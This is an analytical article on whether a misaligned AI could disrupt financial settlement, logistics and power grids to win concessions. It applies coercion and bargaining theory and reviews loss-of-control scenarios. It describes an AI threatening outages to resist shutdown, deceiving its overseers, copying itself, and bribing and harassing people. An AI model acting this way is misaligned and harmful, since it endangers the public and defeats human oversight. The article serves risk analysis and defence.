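# Disrupting economies and supply chains as coercive leverage for a misaligned AI

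## What economic disruption as leverage would mean for an AI

In discussions of AI risk, economic disruption means an AI system interrupting the markets, payments, deliveries, power and fuel that people depend on. The question is whether a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could obtain concessions or do catastrophic damage this way without commanding soldiers or weapons. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI hazards, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish misalignment from misuse, where a person turns an AI on a target, and from systemic risk, where harm arises from the interaction of many systems and institutions. They classify cascading infrastructure failures as a systemic risk. A cascade that a misaligned AI set off on purpose would count as both misalignment and systemic risk, and they acknowledge that many risks fall into more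 than one category.

Well-known people in the field have warned of this kind of harm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November 2026 that losses of control over AI had so far happened in cyberspace but "could easily occur in financial markets", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that a more capable group of misaligned agents might take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, as Rai reports in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*. Both remarks are about damage, not about whether an AI could get anything in exchange for stopping it.

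### Bargaining power and catastrophe

Coercive leverage is the ability to get concessions by threatening harm, or by promising to stop harm already under way. It depends on the AI being able to start and stop the harm. A government that gives in does so to end an outage, so it has no reason to give in if the outage cannot end.

A catastrophe requires lasting harm on a very large scale. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but humanity eventually recovers, and existential if humanity never recovers its full potential. The loss of hundreds of billions of dollars that Amodei describes would be terrible, but it equals only a few percent of one year's output in the euro area alone. An AI could therefore do enough damage to bargain with while falling far short of a catastrophe, and it could also cause a catastrophe without gaining anything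 from it.

Disruption in this sense interrupts services that people and other machines provide, whereas an AI that refuses to work withdraws only its own labour.

### Four targets

Financial markets let people raise money or pass a risk to someone willing to take it. When trading stops or prices become unreliable, companies and governments struggle to borrow, and holders cannot sell what they need to sell. After a buyer and seller agree on a trade, a central securities depository, which records who owns what, has to exchange the security for cash. Europe's shared platform for this, TARGET2-Securities (T2S), handled an average of 922,533 transactions a day in 2025, worth about €1.1 trillion, according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* (2026). When communications between the platform and the depositories broke down in February 2025, the status of trades became unclear, as Business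 Day's *Outage hits ECB's multitrillion euro payment system* (2025) reported. One Dutch broker said his clients faced interest charges on money they had agreed to borrow but never received, according to TimesLIVE's *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025).

When a customer of one bank pays a shop that uses another, the customer's bank has to send both the payment information and the money. The Bank of England's *A brief introduction to the Real-Time Gross Settlement system and CHAPS* explains that the money usually passes between accounts the banks hold with a settlement agent, which for most sterling payment systems is the central bank. CHAPS, Britain's high-value payment system, settles each payment individually, immediately and irrevocably. Most everyday payments are settled net instead. The operator adds up what the banks owe one another over a cycle,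 and each bank pays or receives a single sum. If customers of bank A send £100 million to bank B and customers of bank B send £90 million back, A owes B £10 million. Customers normally see the money from everyday payments before the banks have settled, so these payments can tolerate some delay in settlement, unlike CHAPS payments.

A few high-value payment systems carry most of the money. CHAPS handles 0.4% of British payments by number but 91% by value, and it settles a year's GDP every nine working days, according to the Bank of England's *Payment and settlement statistics*. The euro area's equivalent, T2, settled €1.93 trillion a day in 2025, which the ECB says adds up to the area's annual GDP in about eight days. Banks use incoming payments to fund outgoing ones the same day, and a payment that lacks funds waits in a queue, so a stoppage leaves banks without money they planned to use.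 T2 also carries many urgent customer payments, so its median payment was only €6,770, although the average was €4.5 million. This helps explain why the February 2025 outage, which also hit T2, delayed salaries, pensions and welfare payments for thousands of people in Greece and Austria.

Storing food, medicines and parts ties up money and space, so many shops and factories keep little stock and rely on the next delivery. Deliveries depend on information as well as transport. Even when ships and lorries are working, goods can be stuck because nobody knows what is in which container or who may collect it. How soon shelves empty or production lines halt then depends on how many days of stock are held downstream. Some goods pass through a choke point, which is a route, firm or facility that is hard to replace quickly. A stoppage there affects many customers who have no dealings with one another.

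Electricity has the least slack of the four, because grids store little of it and operators have to match generation to use from moment to moment. Distribution utilities deliver it to customers, and they vary a good deal in size. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes about 500,000 customers as typical of a mid-size American distributor and seven to nine million for a major one. Lights, water pumps, cold stores and card terminals stop when the power does, or soon after, when batteries run down. Fuel travels from refineries through pipelines and depots to road tankers and filling stations, and tanks along the way hold stock, so an interruption takes longer to affect users than a power cut does. But filling stations need electricity to pump fuel, so a long blackout disrupts fuel supply too.

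Disruption to one of these services can disrupt the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could lead to civilisational collapse, describes how financial instability restricts production, logistics failures create shortages, and broken communications delay the response to both.

### Tight coupling and what loosens it

How far a failure spreads depends largely on what the sociologist Charles Perrow calls tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part reaches others quickly, with little slack, stock or time to intervene. Perrow writes in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* that in such a system processing cannot wait, the steps run in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay, reorder or improvise. His example is a university, where someone can stand in for an absent teacher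 and students can take courses in a different sequence.

The US air traffic outage of 13 November 2026 was an everyday example of tight coupling. The US transportation secretary said a contractor's router installation at one radio facility in Arkansas had led to an overload of a government communications network, though investigators had not yet established why. The overload disrupted radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of the country's 22 en route control centres, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026). The authorities stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled over 18,000 flights between that Friday and Sunday.

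Redundancy, manual fallback and substitution all work against coupling. Redundancy is spare capacity, stocks or alternative routes that can replace a part that fails, like the spare wheel in a car. Manual fallback means running a service by hand, on paper or with cash when its automated system is down, as a café does when the card reader fails and the owner writes out receipts. It works only if there is cash in the till and someone remembers the prices. Substitution replaces a missing input with another input, supplier or way of producing. During the November ground stop, a physician assistant at Chicago's O'Hare airport hired a car to get herself and her colleagues home to Minneapolis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is everything just broken?* (2026). Other travellers rented removal vans, according to Newsday's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026).

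Engineers disagree with Perrow about how much of this anyone can plan. He concluded that some serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and that societies should scale back, redesign or abandon the most dangerous ones. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find this too pessimistic because he considers only redundancy as a remedy. They agree that redundancy can backfire. In 1966, a piece of zirconium fitted to a Michigan reactor as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But they argue that designers can also decouple systems, as air traffic control does with separate sectors, limited handovers and ample distance between aircraft. The events of November 2026 complicate that example, because the sectors that were separate in the air shared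 a network on the ground.

Perrow softened his view after the year 2000, when computers with two-digit dates threatened to fail all over the world at once. Repairs made beforehand prevented much of the trouble. Many systems still failed, including cash machines, card systems and power plants, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was "not as tightly coupled as many of us thought". A payment system or a chemical plant may be tightly coupled internally but only loosely tied to its neighbours. He also observed that buffers and substitutes have to be designed into tightly coupled systems, whereas in loosely coupled ones they often exist by chance. An AI planning a disruption could therefore study the designed backups in advance, but would find it much harder to predict what thousands of inconvenienced people would improvise.

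The year 2000 bug was an easier test than a deliberate attack would be, though, because everyone knew the date in advance and nobody was choosing where the faults would fall. Wider use of AI could also cause systems that used to fail separately to fail together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that organisations relying on similar models may make correlated decisions and share the same weaknesses, but acknowledges that diversification and reliable fallbacks reduce this risk.

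### The chain of conditions for leverage

Disruption gives an AI leverage only if five conditions hold together: the AI has access, the effect is large, the effect outlasts repair, the target believes the demand, and the target cannot take back its concession afterwards.

An AI can gain access to an organisation's systems without breaking in. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from open sources, describes a threat called institutional compromise, in which economic or political pressure leads an organisation to give an AI agent broad access to its trading, grid or logistics systems, and the agent exploits or mishandles them. In the paper's invented example, a defence ministry puts an AI in charge of military supplies. The AI reroutes goods based on its own assessment of threats and gives its overseers explanations that satisfy them without revealing how much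 it decides alone. An AI can also gain access by breaking in, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026.

The harm a disruption causes has to be in proportion to the demand. A few hours without email might be enough to extract a minor concession, such as an apology, but making a government give up its power to switch an AI off would take much greater losses. Those losses would have to persist after people had turned to substitutes and manual methods.

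Many imaginable threats would fail because the disruption would end too soon. The time to restore is how long it takes to bring a service back to a stated level, and officials who expect it to be only a day have little reason to negotiate. American air travel was getting back to normal two days after the ground stop. One software update interrupted T2 twice in about a week in the summer of 2026, and the ECB had fixed the second fault by the start of business on 6 July, with some delays left to clear, according to The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week* (2026). To keep its leverage, an AI would have to keep causing new failures or make itself hard to remove. The AI in the invented defence ministry has become hard to remove, because after six months staff can no longer override it without disrupting operations.

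The target must also believe that the AI caused the harm, can keep it going and will stop if its demand is met. Even the cause can be hard to establish. In the same week as the ground stop, Microsoft's email and JPMorgan Chase's banking systems also failed, and the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on an unnamed contact's theory that AI was responsible, though he also said he was 98% certain that there had been no cyberattack. The aviation authority, Microsoft and the bank each gave an ordinary technical explanation, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*. Accidents are frequent enough that an AI could claim one it didn't cause, so a sensible official would discount such claims. Whether anyone would trust the promise to stop is a central problem of bargaining theory.

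Finally, the concession has to last after the harm ends. A promise to leave an AI running is worth little once power is back and engineers have closed off the AI's access, because the people who made the promise can break it. But they cannot take back a secret the AI has published or a copy of the AI that has left their control. An AI that understood this would ask for irreversible concessions, which are also the ones a government has most reason to refuse.

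If the five conditions were independent and each had an even chance of holding, all five would hold one time in 32. They are not independent, since deep access tends to increase both the size and duration of the disruption, and nobody knows the real odds. Still, the example shows why access alone is little evidence that all five hold. An AI seeking catastrophe rather than leverage would not need people to believe a demand or make a lasting concession, but the harm would have to persist despite both repairs and people's efforts to adapt. The two aims also conflict, because the more permanent the damage is, the less an AI can offer by promising to stop.

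No misaligned AI is known to have disrupted an economy to win a concession, so the evidence is indirect. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates that a scenario in which a runaway security AI severely slows hospitals and ports would cost $13.3 trillion, within a range of $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion, based on an analogy with a severe hurricane. The other evidence comes from bargaining theory, written scenarios, expert surveys, economic models, accidents, cyberattacks, coercion by states, experiments with AI systems, and incidents in which AI systems have escaped their operators' control.

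## The theory of threats and bargaining

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes taking something by force from making its owner hand it over. A strong enough army can seize a port whatever the inhabitants want, but a coercer depends on what they want, because hurting them helps the coercer only if they change their behaviour to avoid more pain. An AI would be taking what it wanted if it copied itself onto outside computers, and coercing if it kept card payment systems offline until its developer restored its access.

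Harm already done is useful to a coercer mainly as proof that more can follow. The victim has to know what the coercer wants and believe that refusing will bring the harm. The victim also needs assurance that the harm will stop if it complies. Without assurance, Schelling writes, the prospect of certain death "may stun him, but it gives him no choice". The two sides' interests also have to overlap a little. The victim has to prefer making the concession to suffering the harm, and the coercer has to care more about getting the concession than about causing pain. An AI that wanted computing time could strike such a bargain, but one that wanted people gone could not, because it would have nothing to offer them.

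Strategists call a threat meant to make someone act or undo something compellence, and a threat meant to stop someone from acting deterrence. An AI that warned of blackouts if anyone tried to delete it would be practising deterrence, while one that caused a blackout and demanded more computing power would be practising compellence. A government that gives in to compellence usually has to do so visibly, which adds embarrassment to whatever it concedes, whereas a deterred government can do nothing and deny that it was ever afraid.

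Whether coercion works also depends on who suffers. The German air raids of 1940 terrified Londoners, but Churchill's government saw them mainly as a source of inefficiency, because people arrived late for work or were afraid to go. An outage that ruins shopkeepers might likewise leave a cabinet unmoved. Schelling also judges that blockade and bombing could not coerce an enemy on their own in Europe in either world war, although they might have been enough against Japan. These campaigns were meant to make whole economies suffer, and the states behind them could sustain them for years. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* presumes that his theory shaped expectations for Rolling Thunder, the American bombing campaign that began in 1965 and failed to make North Vietnam give up the war. The article concedes that such influence is hard to prove, and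 Schelling himself denied any direct influence on policy.

### When a target gives in

Schelling's conditions can be turned into a simple rule. A target gives in when

cost of conceding < (chance of harm if it refuses − chance of harm if it complies) × loss

where the loss is the daily loss multiplied by the number of days it takes to restore service.

Suppose, for illustration, that a disruption would cost a country $8 billion a day and take engineers ten days to repair, for a total loss of $80 billion. Officials put the chance of disruption at 80% if they refuse the demand and 10% if they comply. Complying therefore reduces the risk by 70 percentage points, which is worth $56 billion to them, so they would do better to grant any demand that costs less than that. The table varies these invented numbers a few at a time.

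| Case | Loss per day | Days to restore | Chance of harm if target refuses | Chance of harm if target complies | Largest demand worth meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $8bn | 10 | 0.8 | 0.1 | $56bn |
| Good fallback | $4bn | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | $11.2bn |
| Weak assurance | $8bn | 10 | 0.8 | 0.6 | $16bn |
| Doubtful threat | $8bn | 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | $16bn |
| Good fallback and weak assurance | $4bn | 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | $3.2bn |

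Manual fallback that halves the daily loss, together with repairs that take four days instead of ten, removes four-fifths of the AI's leverage. These measures work whatever the AI intends, so officials can prepare them without understanding their opponent. Doubting the AI's promise has the same effect in this example as doubting its threat, since each leaves a gap of only 20 percentage points between refusing and complying. This is a problem for the AI, because behaving recklessly to make its threat believable also makes it harder for officials to believe that it would stop.

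Once the harm is under way, the target can't recover the money already lost, so only the losses it can still avoid count. Six days into the ten-day outage, the remaining four days would cost $32 billion, and the largest demand worth meeting has fallen from $56 billion to $22.4 billion. That amount keeps falling for as long as the target can hold out, unless the AI keeps causing new failures.

The rule is crude because it counts every day of an outage as an equal loss, although the later days may be much worse than the early ones as stocks and batteries run out. It also uses a single figure for the loss from conceding, which has to cover everything a concession might lead to, including further demands from an AI that has learned that threats work. For a demand such as permanent freedom from human control, that figure could be larger than any loss from an outage.

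### The bargaining range

The discussion so far has left out the coercer's own losses. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) includes both sides' losses in one model. It asks why rational opponents fight at all. Because war destroys things, both should prefer to agree in advance on roughly what the war would have decided and share what the fighting would have destroyed.

In his example, two people are dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each ($50 minus the $20 cost), so both do better with any split that leaves each of them more than $30. More generally, let p be the coercer's chance of winning, and let a and b be the coercer's and the target's costs of fighting, measured as shares of the prize. If both sides are indifferent to risk, they both prefer a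 settlement to a fight when the coercer's share is between p − a and p + b, an interval called the bargaining range.

Disruption raises b, the target's cost of conflict. If an AI could double that cost from $20 to $40, fighting would be worth only $10 to the target, and the range of possible settlements would widen from $30–70 to $30–90 for the AI. Every added settlement is worse for the target than those available before. Fearon shows that when one side knows everything about the other and can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it asks for the top of the range. A threat of disruption can therefore make a peaceful settlement easier to find but its terms worse for the target.

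Costs in this model are relative to the value of what is at stake, so a side that cares a great deal about the issue has a low b even if the fight would be expensive in dollars. An $80 billion outage might persuade a government to restore an AI's access to some servers but not to give up its ability to switch the AI off, if officials believe that human survival could depend on that ability.

### Why bargaining fails

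One reason people fight even when a range of acceptable settlements exists is private information. If both people in the $100 example are sure they will win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split gives both of them that much. They could in principle compare what they know, but each gains by exaggerating. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight because Russia would have had reason to say this even if it was bluffing. Their foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

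A side may also need to keep secret the strengths it would like to advertise. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's own chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. Fearon argues that Japan could not correct them, because Russia would have disbelieved mere claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. An AI would face a similar difficulty. Proof that it could disrupt a payment system would show engineers where to look for the weakness, and an unsupported claim would sound like a hoax. To be believed, a side has to do something that a bluffer would avoid. For an AI, that might mean causing a real outage, which would alert its target.

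The other reason is that a side may be unable to bind itself to a settlement. Fearon's main case is a rival that is growing stronger. It might promise to be moderate later, but once it is strong it will have reason to ask for more, and no court can hold it to the promise. The declining side may then prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

In an invented example of his formula, an AI and its target dispute a prize worth 1 a year. Both value each year at 90% of the year before, so the prize is worth 10 over all years. The AI has a 20% chance of winning a fight now and a 70% chance from next year on. The target loses 2 by fighting, whoever wins. If it fights now, it can expect 80% of 10, minus 2, which is 6. If it waits, the AI will demand 90% of the prize from next year on, the most the target would accept rather than fight. The target can then expect only 1.9 in total,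 even if the AI takes nothing in the first year. It therefore fights at once, although both sides know the odds and want to avoid the losses from fighting. If the AI's chance stayed at 20%, bargaining would give the target at least as much as fighting.

The target attacks when d × p₂ − p₁ is greater than b × (1 − d)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rival's chances now and later, and d is the weight on next year relative to this one. A large jump in the rival's power makes the left side large. Powell (2006) likewise finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down. He also shows that a bargaining range exists even in disputes over things that nobody can divide, such as a throne, where Fearon thought there might be no acceptable settlement. The difficulty in these disputes is therefore again one of commitment.

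Economic leverage can itself be what the other side fears. In Fearon's interpretation, the United States fought the 1991 war over Kuwait to prevent Iraq from dominating the oil supply and gaining bargaining power over an economy that relied on oil, rather than because it expected Iraq to invade America next. Similarly, if an AI revealed a growing ability to disrupt markets or power supplies, the sensible response might be to shut it down while that was still possible.

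A first-strike advantage makes a peaceful bargain harder to reach. If attacking first raised either person's chance of winning the $100 from 50% to 80%, a surprise attack would be worth $60 to each, and no division of $100 can give both of them $60. Fearon doubts that this happens in so extreme a form between states, because they live for years with the same weapons without attacking. He thinks that first-strike advantages usually narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which leaves less room for other mistakes. With an AI, both sides could gain a lot by acting first, since engineers may be able to shut it down only before it spreads, and it may be able to use its access only before they find it.

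### Humans and AIs as opponents

Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, warned that an AI might come to see people as a threat to its existence and try to eliminate them. But opponents who see each other as threats usually settle rather than fight. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Simon Goldstein uses Fearon's model to ask whether humans and AIs would settle too. He considers AIs that have goals in conflict with human ones, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. The model doesn't cover far stronger AIs, because they would have no need to bargain with humans.

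Goldstein expects each side to know little about the other. Scores on AI tests don't translate into a chance of winning a conflict, there is no earlier conflict of this kind to learn from, and people cannot easily tell how an AI will pursue its goals. He acknowledges the objection that two equally unsure sides could still agree on the odds and settle. He replies that AIs and humans may draw different conclusions from the same data, and that many people will assume an AI can never be more than an obedient tool. Officials who think so will put their chance of victory at 100% and see nothing to bargain about. Bluffing also works better when neither side can check the other's claims.

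Goldstein also expects power to shift quickly, as larger models gain abilities, sometimes suddenly, and as AIs help to build better AIs. Some of the concessions an AI might want most would themselves shift power. If humans give up an off switch or let an AI improve itself, they have less to bargain with next time. But Goldstein cites later work by Fearon in which a deal is still possible if power shifts gradually, and he proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities. A rising side can also avoid an attack by giving up some sources of its new strength. An AI might accept a limit on its computing power, for example, but people would need a way to check that it complied.

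Coercive disruption is a limited form of conflict, which requires both sides to hold back. In Goldstein's model, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. A side that goes all out against a restrained opponent gets 0.3 and leaves the opponent with nothing. With those numbers, holding back is the better choice only if a side is more than 50% confident that the other will do the same. Conspicuous limits, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, have helped states reach that confidence. Both sides respect these limits because both have something equivalent to lose. AIs may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. An AI that meant only to stop payments for a week would have no established way to show that it would go no further, and a government might reasonably respond as if to a general attack.

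Goldstein's remedies range from better measurement of AI capabilities to giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. He also borrows the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of a published "price list", here matching each human city with a computing cluster so that an AI would know what it stood to lose. The list would deter an AI only if people could find the clusters it was using.

### Attack, trade and chicken

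In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law pushes humans and AIs towards conflict. The law treats an AI as its company's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the AI can foresee this, so it has reason to resist. If it resists, the government will probably take the company's side. The company keeps most of the benefit of a shutdown but shares the risk of retaliation with everyone else the AI might target.

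They model this as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. Each gets 3,000 if both ignore each other and 1,000 if both attack. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. Attacking gives each side a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the result depends only on how the payoffs are ranked.

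In Salib and Goldstein's model, an attack aims to disable the other side permanently. They reason that anything less invites a counterattack, since an AI that killed one chief executive to avoid being shut down would then face a much broader coalition. This is a good argument against coercive disruption, which by design leaves the target able to respond. However, the model fits the subject badly in one respect, because neither side can make a threat in it.

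Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible, including chicken, in which mutual attack is the worst result for both sides. Changing the payoff for mutual attack from 1,000 to minus 1,000 turns their table into a game of chicken. Humans who were convinced that the AI would attack regardless would then do better to yield and get nothing than to fight and lose 1,000, so the AI would gain by committing itself first. Humans would gain in the same way if they committed first, for instance by adopting a policy of never negotiating with an AI. Salib and Goldstein prefer the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many conflicts without law and is the hardest kind to resolve. The second reason is a good one for planning for a prisoner's dilemma, but it isn't evidence that one is more likely.

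They start from the observation that further punishment cannot deter an AI that already expects to be shut down. They think a legal right not to be shut down would not reliably help either, because humans cannot credibly promise to honour it as AIs grow stronger. A coercing AI might demand something close to this right, and might then find the concession worth little. A contract not to attack each other would also fail, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. They propose instead that AIs should be able to own property, make ordinary contracts and sue for wrongs. A human might trade computing power for a cancer cure, for example, and courts could enforce each of many such small deals. As the deals accumulated, both sides would come to gain more from peace than from victory.

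Salib and Goldstein respond to the objection that people may soon have nothing to sell by arguing that even when AIs are better at everything, their time may be so valuable that they gain by leaving some work to humans. But trade would also place AIs deeper inside markets and supply chains, where they could do more harm, even as it gave them more to lose from doing it. Trade makes coercion less likely only if what AIs stand to lose grows faster than their ability to do harm, and the theory does not show which will. Salib and Goldstein also say that these rights are no panacea.

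### The cost of a threat to the AI

In these models both sides know who their opponent is. An AI might try to stay anonymous, which would protect it from being shut down but weaken its threat. A target cannot comply unless it knows what would end the harm, so the AI has to send a demand and show that the sender is causing the harm. Criminals who collect ransoms can do this under a pseudonym because money can be paid to a stranger. Much of what a misaligned AI might want is harder to request anonymously, because a demand to keep a certain model running or to lift the restrictions on it would make that model the obvious suspect.

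Once people know which AI is responsible, they can try to switch it off. In the hypothetical $80 billion case, if a shutdown attempt had a 50% chance of success and the harm would end with the AI, the chance of harm after a refusal would fall from 80% to 40%, and the largest demand worth meeting would fall from $56 billion to $24 billion. A shutdown would not stop damage that continues without the AI, but people would have reason to pay the AI to end that damage only if it could repair what human engineers could not.

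Shutting down the AI and relying on its promise are both more complicated if it has copies. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best treated as a single decision-maker. If they are right, one copy's promise might bind the others better than a government's promise binds its successors. But the target cannot easily count the copies or check that none has changed, and a single copy that carries on would break the promise. If ten copies each had an independent 5% chance of ignoring a deal, the chance of at least one ignoring it would be about 40%. Replacing the original 10% with 40% lowers the $56 billion to $32 billion. Truly identical copies would tend to keep or break the deal together, which would bring the chance back towards 5%, but the target would have to trust that they were identical.

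An AI also needs electricity, chips and data centres. A national blackout would endanger the computers it runs on once their backup generators ran out of fuel. Disrupted shipping would hurt it more slowly, by delaying replacement parts, and a halt in payments might not affect a running data centre for some time. Copies in another country would make it less vulnerable to all of these. Schelling points out that one side's pain does not cancel the other's, but that a side's willingness to hurt, and so the credibility of its threat, depends on how much the other side can hurt it in return. He compares this to a driver who forces his way into an intersection, threatening to damage both cars and hoping the other driver values his own. An AI that threatened the grid it runs on would be in that driver's position, and officials who knew this might estimate a 30% chance, rather than 80%, that it would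 carry out a long blackout. This is the doubtful threat in the table, which supports a demand of at most $16 billion.

An AI's dependence on the grid restrains it only if it expects to survive by holding back. An AI that believes its developers will delete it next week loses little by bringing down its own power supply, so its threat is more credible. People therefore have to assure the AI that it will survive if it holds back, and the AI has to assure them that the harm will end. But people could break their promise once the outage ended, so the AI has reason to keep some means of disruption in reserve. Officials who suspect this will have less reason to believe the harm is over.

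## Scenarios, exercises and expert surveys

Bargaining theory describes an opponent that makes demands, but most writers on AI risk have imagined AIs that do great harm or take power without asking for anything. An influential early example is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which breaks the danger into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. In the fourth step, misaligned AIs seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total, a figure Carlsmith used as a rough mark of seriousness and did not tie to any particular kind of disruption. In the fifth, this grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith gave the fifth step a 40% chance if the fourth occurred, so he thought trillion-dollar damage would more likely than not stop short of disempowerment. He put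 the probability of all six steps happening by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%.

### Twelve scenarios with a price

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects later and more specific accounts of what might break. Stix and her co-authors reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that explain in some detail how people could lose control of an AI, and kept the 12 whose outcomes they could put a monetary value on. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, which Carlsmith had called a "salient route" to disempowering people. Two are engineered pandemics, and one is a slow rise in anxiety caused by an email assistant. The other five involve some kind of economic disruption.

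| What happens | Estimated cost | Basis of the estimate | Place on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have to halt a web of automated companies, which causes decades of hardship | $16.7tn | A 15% fall in world output, as in 1929–32 | 90 |
| A security AI locks administrators out, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl | $13.3tn | Two hurricanes scaled up to the whole United States | 89 |
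| Military AIs start skirmishes that disrupt Asian trade routes | $5.5tn | Two published estimates for a conflict over Taiwan | 86 |
| AIs that manage the grid impose long blackouts | $2.26tn | Undelivered electricity in the EU and the United States | 84 |
| An AI steals from financial systems | $3bn | The scenario's own words, "billions of dollars" | 64 |

The last column uses the formula from Stix and colleagues' graph. A loss of $1 scores 0, a loss of $550 trillion (roughly the cost they assign to extinction) scores 100, and every tenfold increase in cost adds about seven points. The blackout therefore scores 84, even though extinction costs 240 times as much.

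They sort the scenarios into three degrees. A deviation costs less than $1.4 billion and is easy to contain. They took that threshold from a 2011 American government assessment of which cyberattacks count as national events and adjusted it for inflation. Bounded loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it at great expense. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. The four extinction scenarios are strict, and the other eight, which include everything in the table, are bounded.

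The graph's second axis, persistence, matters more for leverage than cost does. Stix and colleagues define it as how hard it is to keep the AI from doing further harm and to halt the harm it has already begun. An AI that wanted to bargain would need both to be hard for people, but it would also need to be able to halt the harm itself. They don't measure persistence separately. They reason that longer events cost more, so they use the same dollar figure for both axes, and every scenario falls on the diagonal. A ruinous outage that ended before anyone could negotiate would be plotted at the same point as a milder one that lasted for months, if the total cost was the same.

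Of the 12 scenarios, only the least damaging looks much like coercion. In it, an AI makes illicit copies of itself, which steal billions of dollars and use the money to bribe people into approving the AI's changes to computer code. People who try to stop the copies find their bank accounts emptied and are harassed wherever they go online. The AI avoids several of the obstacles to coercing a state because it puts pressure on individuals, who are much weaker than a government, and wants a small favour from each that may be hard to undo. The AIs in the grid and security scenarios do hundreds or thousands of times more damage, but they are pursuing their assigned tasks too zealously and have no demands to make. The amount of damage in a scenario is therefore a poor guide to how much leverage it gives the AI.

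The price estimates are also rough. The upper estimate for the security AI, $25.4 trillion, assumes that the United States would lose 87% of its output, because Hurricane Maria's damage to Puerto Rico in 2017 equalled that share of the island's output. But a computer lockout would not destroy buildings and power lines as a hurricane does. The 12 scenarios also do not show which outcomes are likely. Stix and colleagues set aside 28 scenarios that they could not price, acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to price, and do not estimate the probability of any scenario. They recommend limiting where organisations deploy AI systems, which tools the systems can reach and what they have permission to do. This would restrict access, the first condition for leverage, without requiring anyone to predict which scenario will occur.

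### Three months of missing electricity

In the blackout scenario, which comes from Kalra and Boudreaux (2025), AIs cut power to balance the grid, and worried customers buy batteries, which adds to demand. The AIs respond by throttling battery production and imposing longer cuts, and by 2028 some are blocking human intervention. To estimate the cost, Stix and colleagues assume that between 5% and 15% of electricity demand in the EU and the United States goes unmet for three months. They multiply the shortfall by the value of lost load, an estimate of what each undelivered megawatt-hour costs its users.

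At the upper end, the EU lacks 101.25 million megawatt-hours. At $10,000 each, the shortfall costs about $1 trillion, or $11 billion a day. At $15,000, the top of the paper's range, it costs $1.5 trillion, and adding the United States brings the total to $3.69 trillion. At the lower end, the EU and the United States together lack 82.04 million megawatt-hours, which cost $820 billion at $10,000 each. The paper's appendix gives this as $0.82 billion, which is a thousand times too small, but its midpoint of $2.26 trillion is based on the correct figure.

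The range of $10,000 to $15,000 was an estimate for outages of eight to 16 hours. Using it for three months assumes that a megawatt-hour missing in the twelfth week costs as much as one missing on the first night. Some losses, such as food spoiling in freezers, happen only once. People also adapt, for example by moving shifts to the hours when there is power or by hiring generators. Other losses grow, as small firms run out of savings and hospitals run short of fuel for their generators. If adaptation cut the cost to $3,000 per megawatt-hour after the first week, the EU's loss would be about $360 billion instead of $1 trillion. If the growing losses doubled it to $20,000, the total would be nearly $2 trillion. The $3,000 and $20,000 rates are invented to show how much the total depends on changes in the cost per megawatt-hour during the outage, which the calculation leaves out.

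A single price also doesn't reflect how a shortage is distributed. The estimated loss from a 15% shortfall over three months is the same whether everyone loses power for 3.6 scheduled hours a day or about one customer in seven has none at all. Applying the price to a complete blackout also gives odd results. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, three months of all American electricity comes to $9.7 trillion, while the American economy produces only about $7.3 trillion in that time. This isn't strictly impossible, because the value of lost load includes discomfort and other losses that economic output leaves out, but it is a reason for caution.

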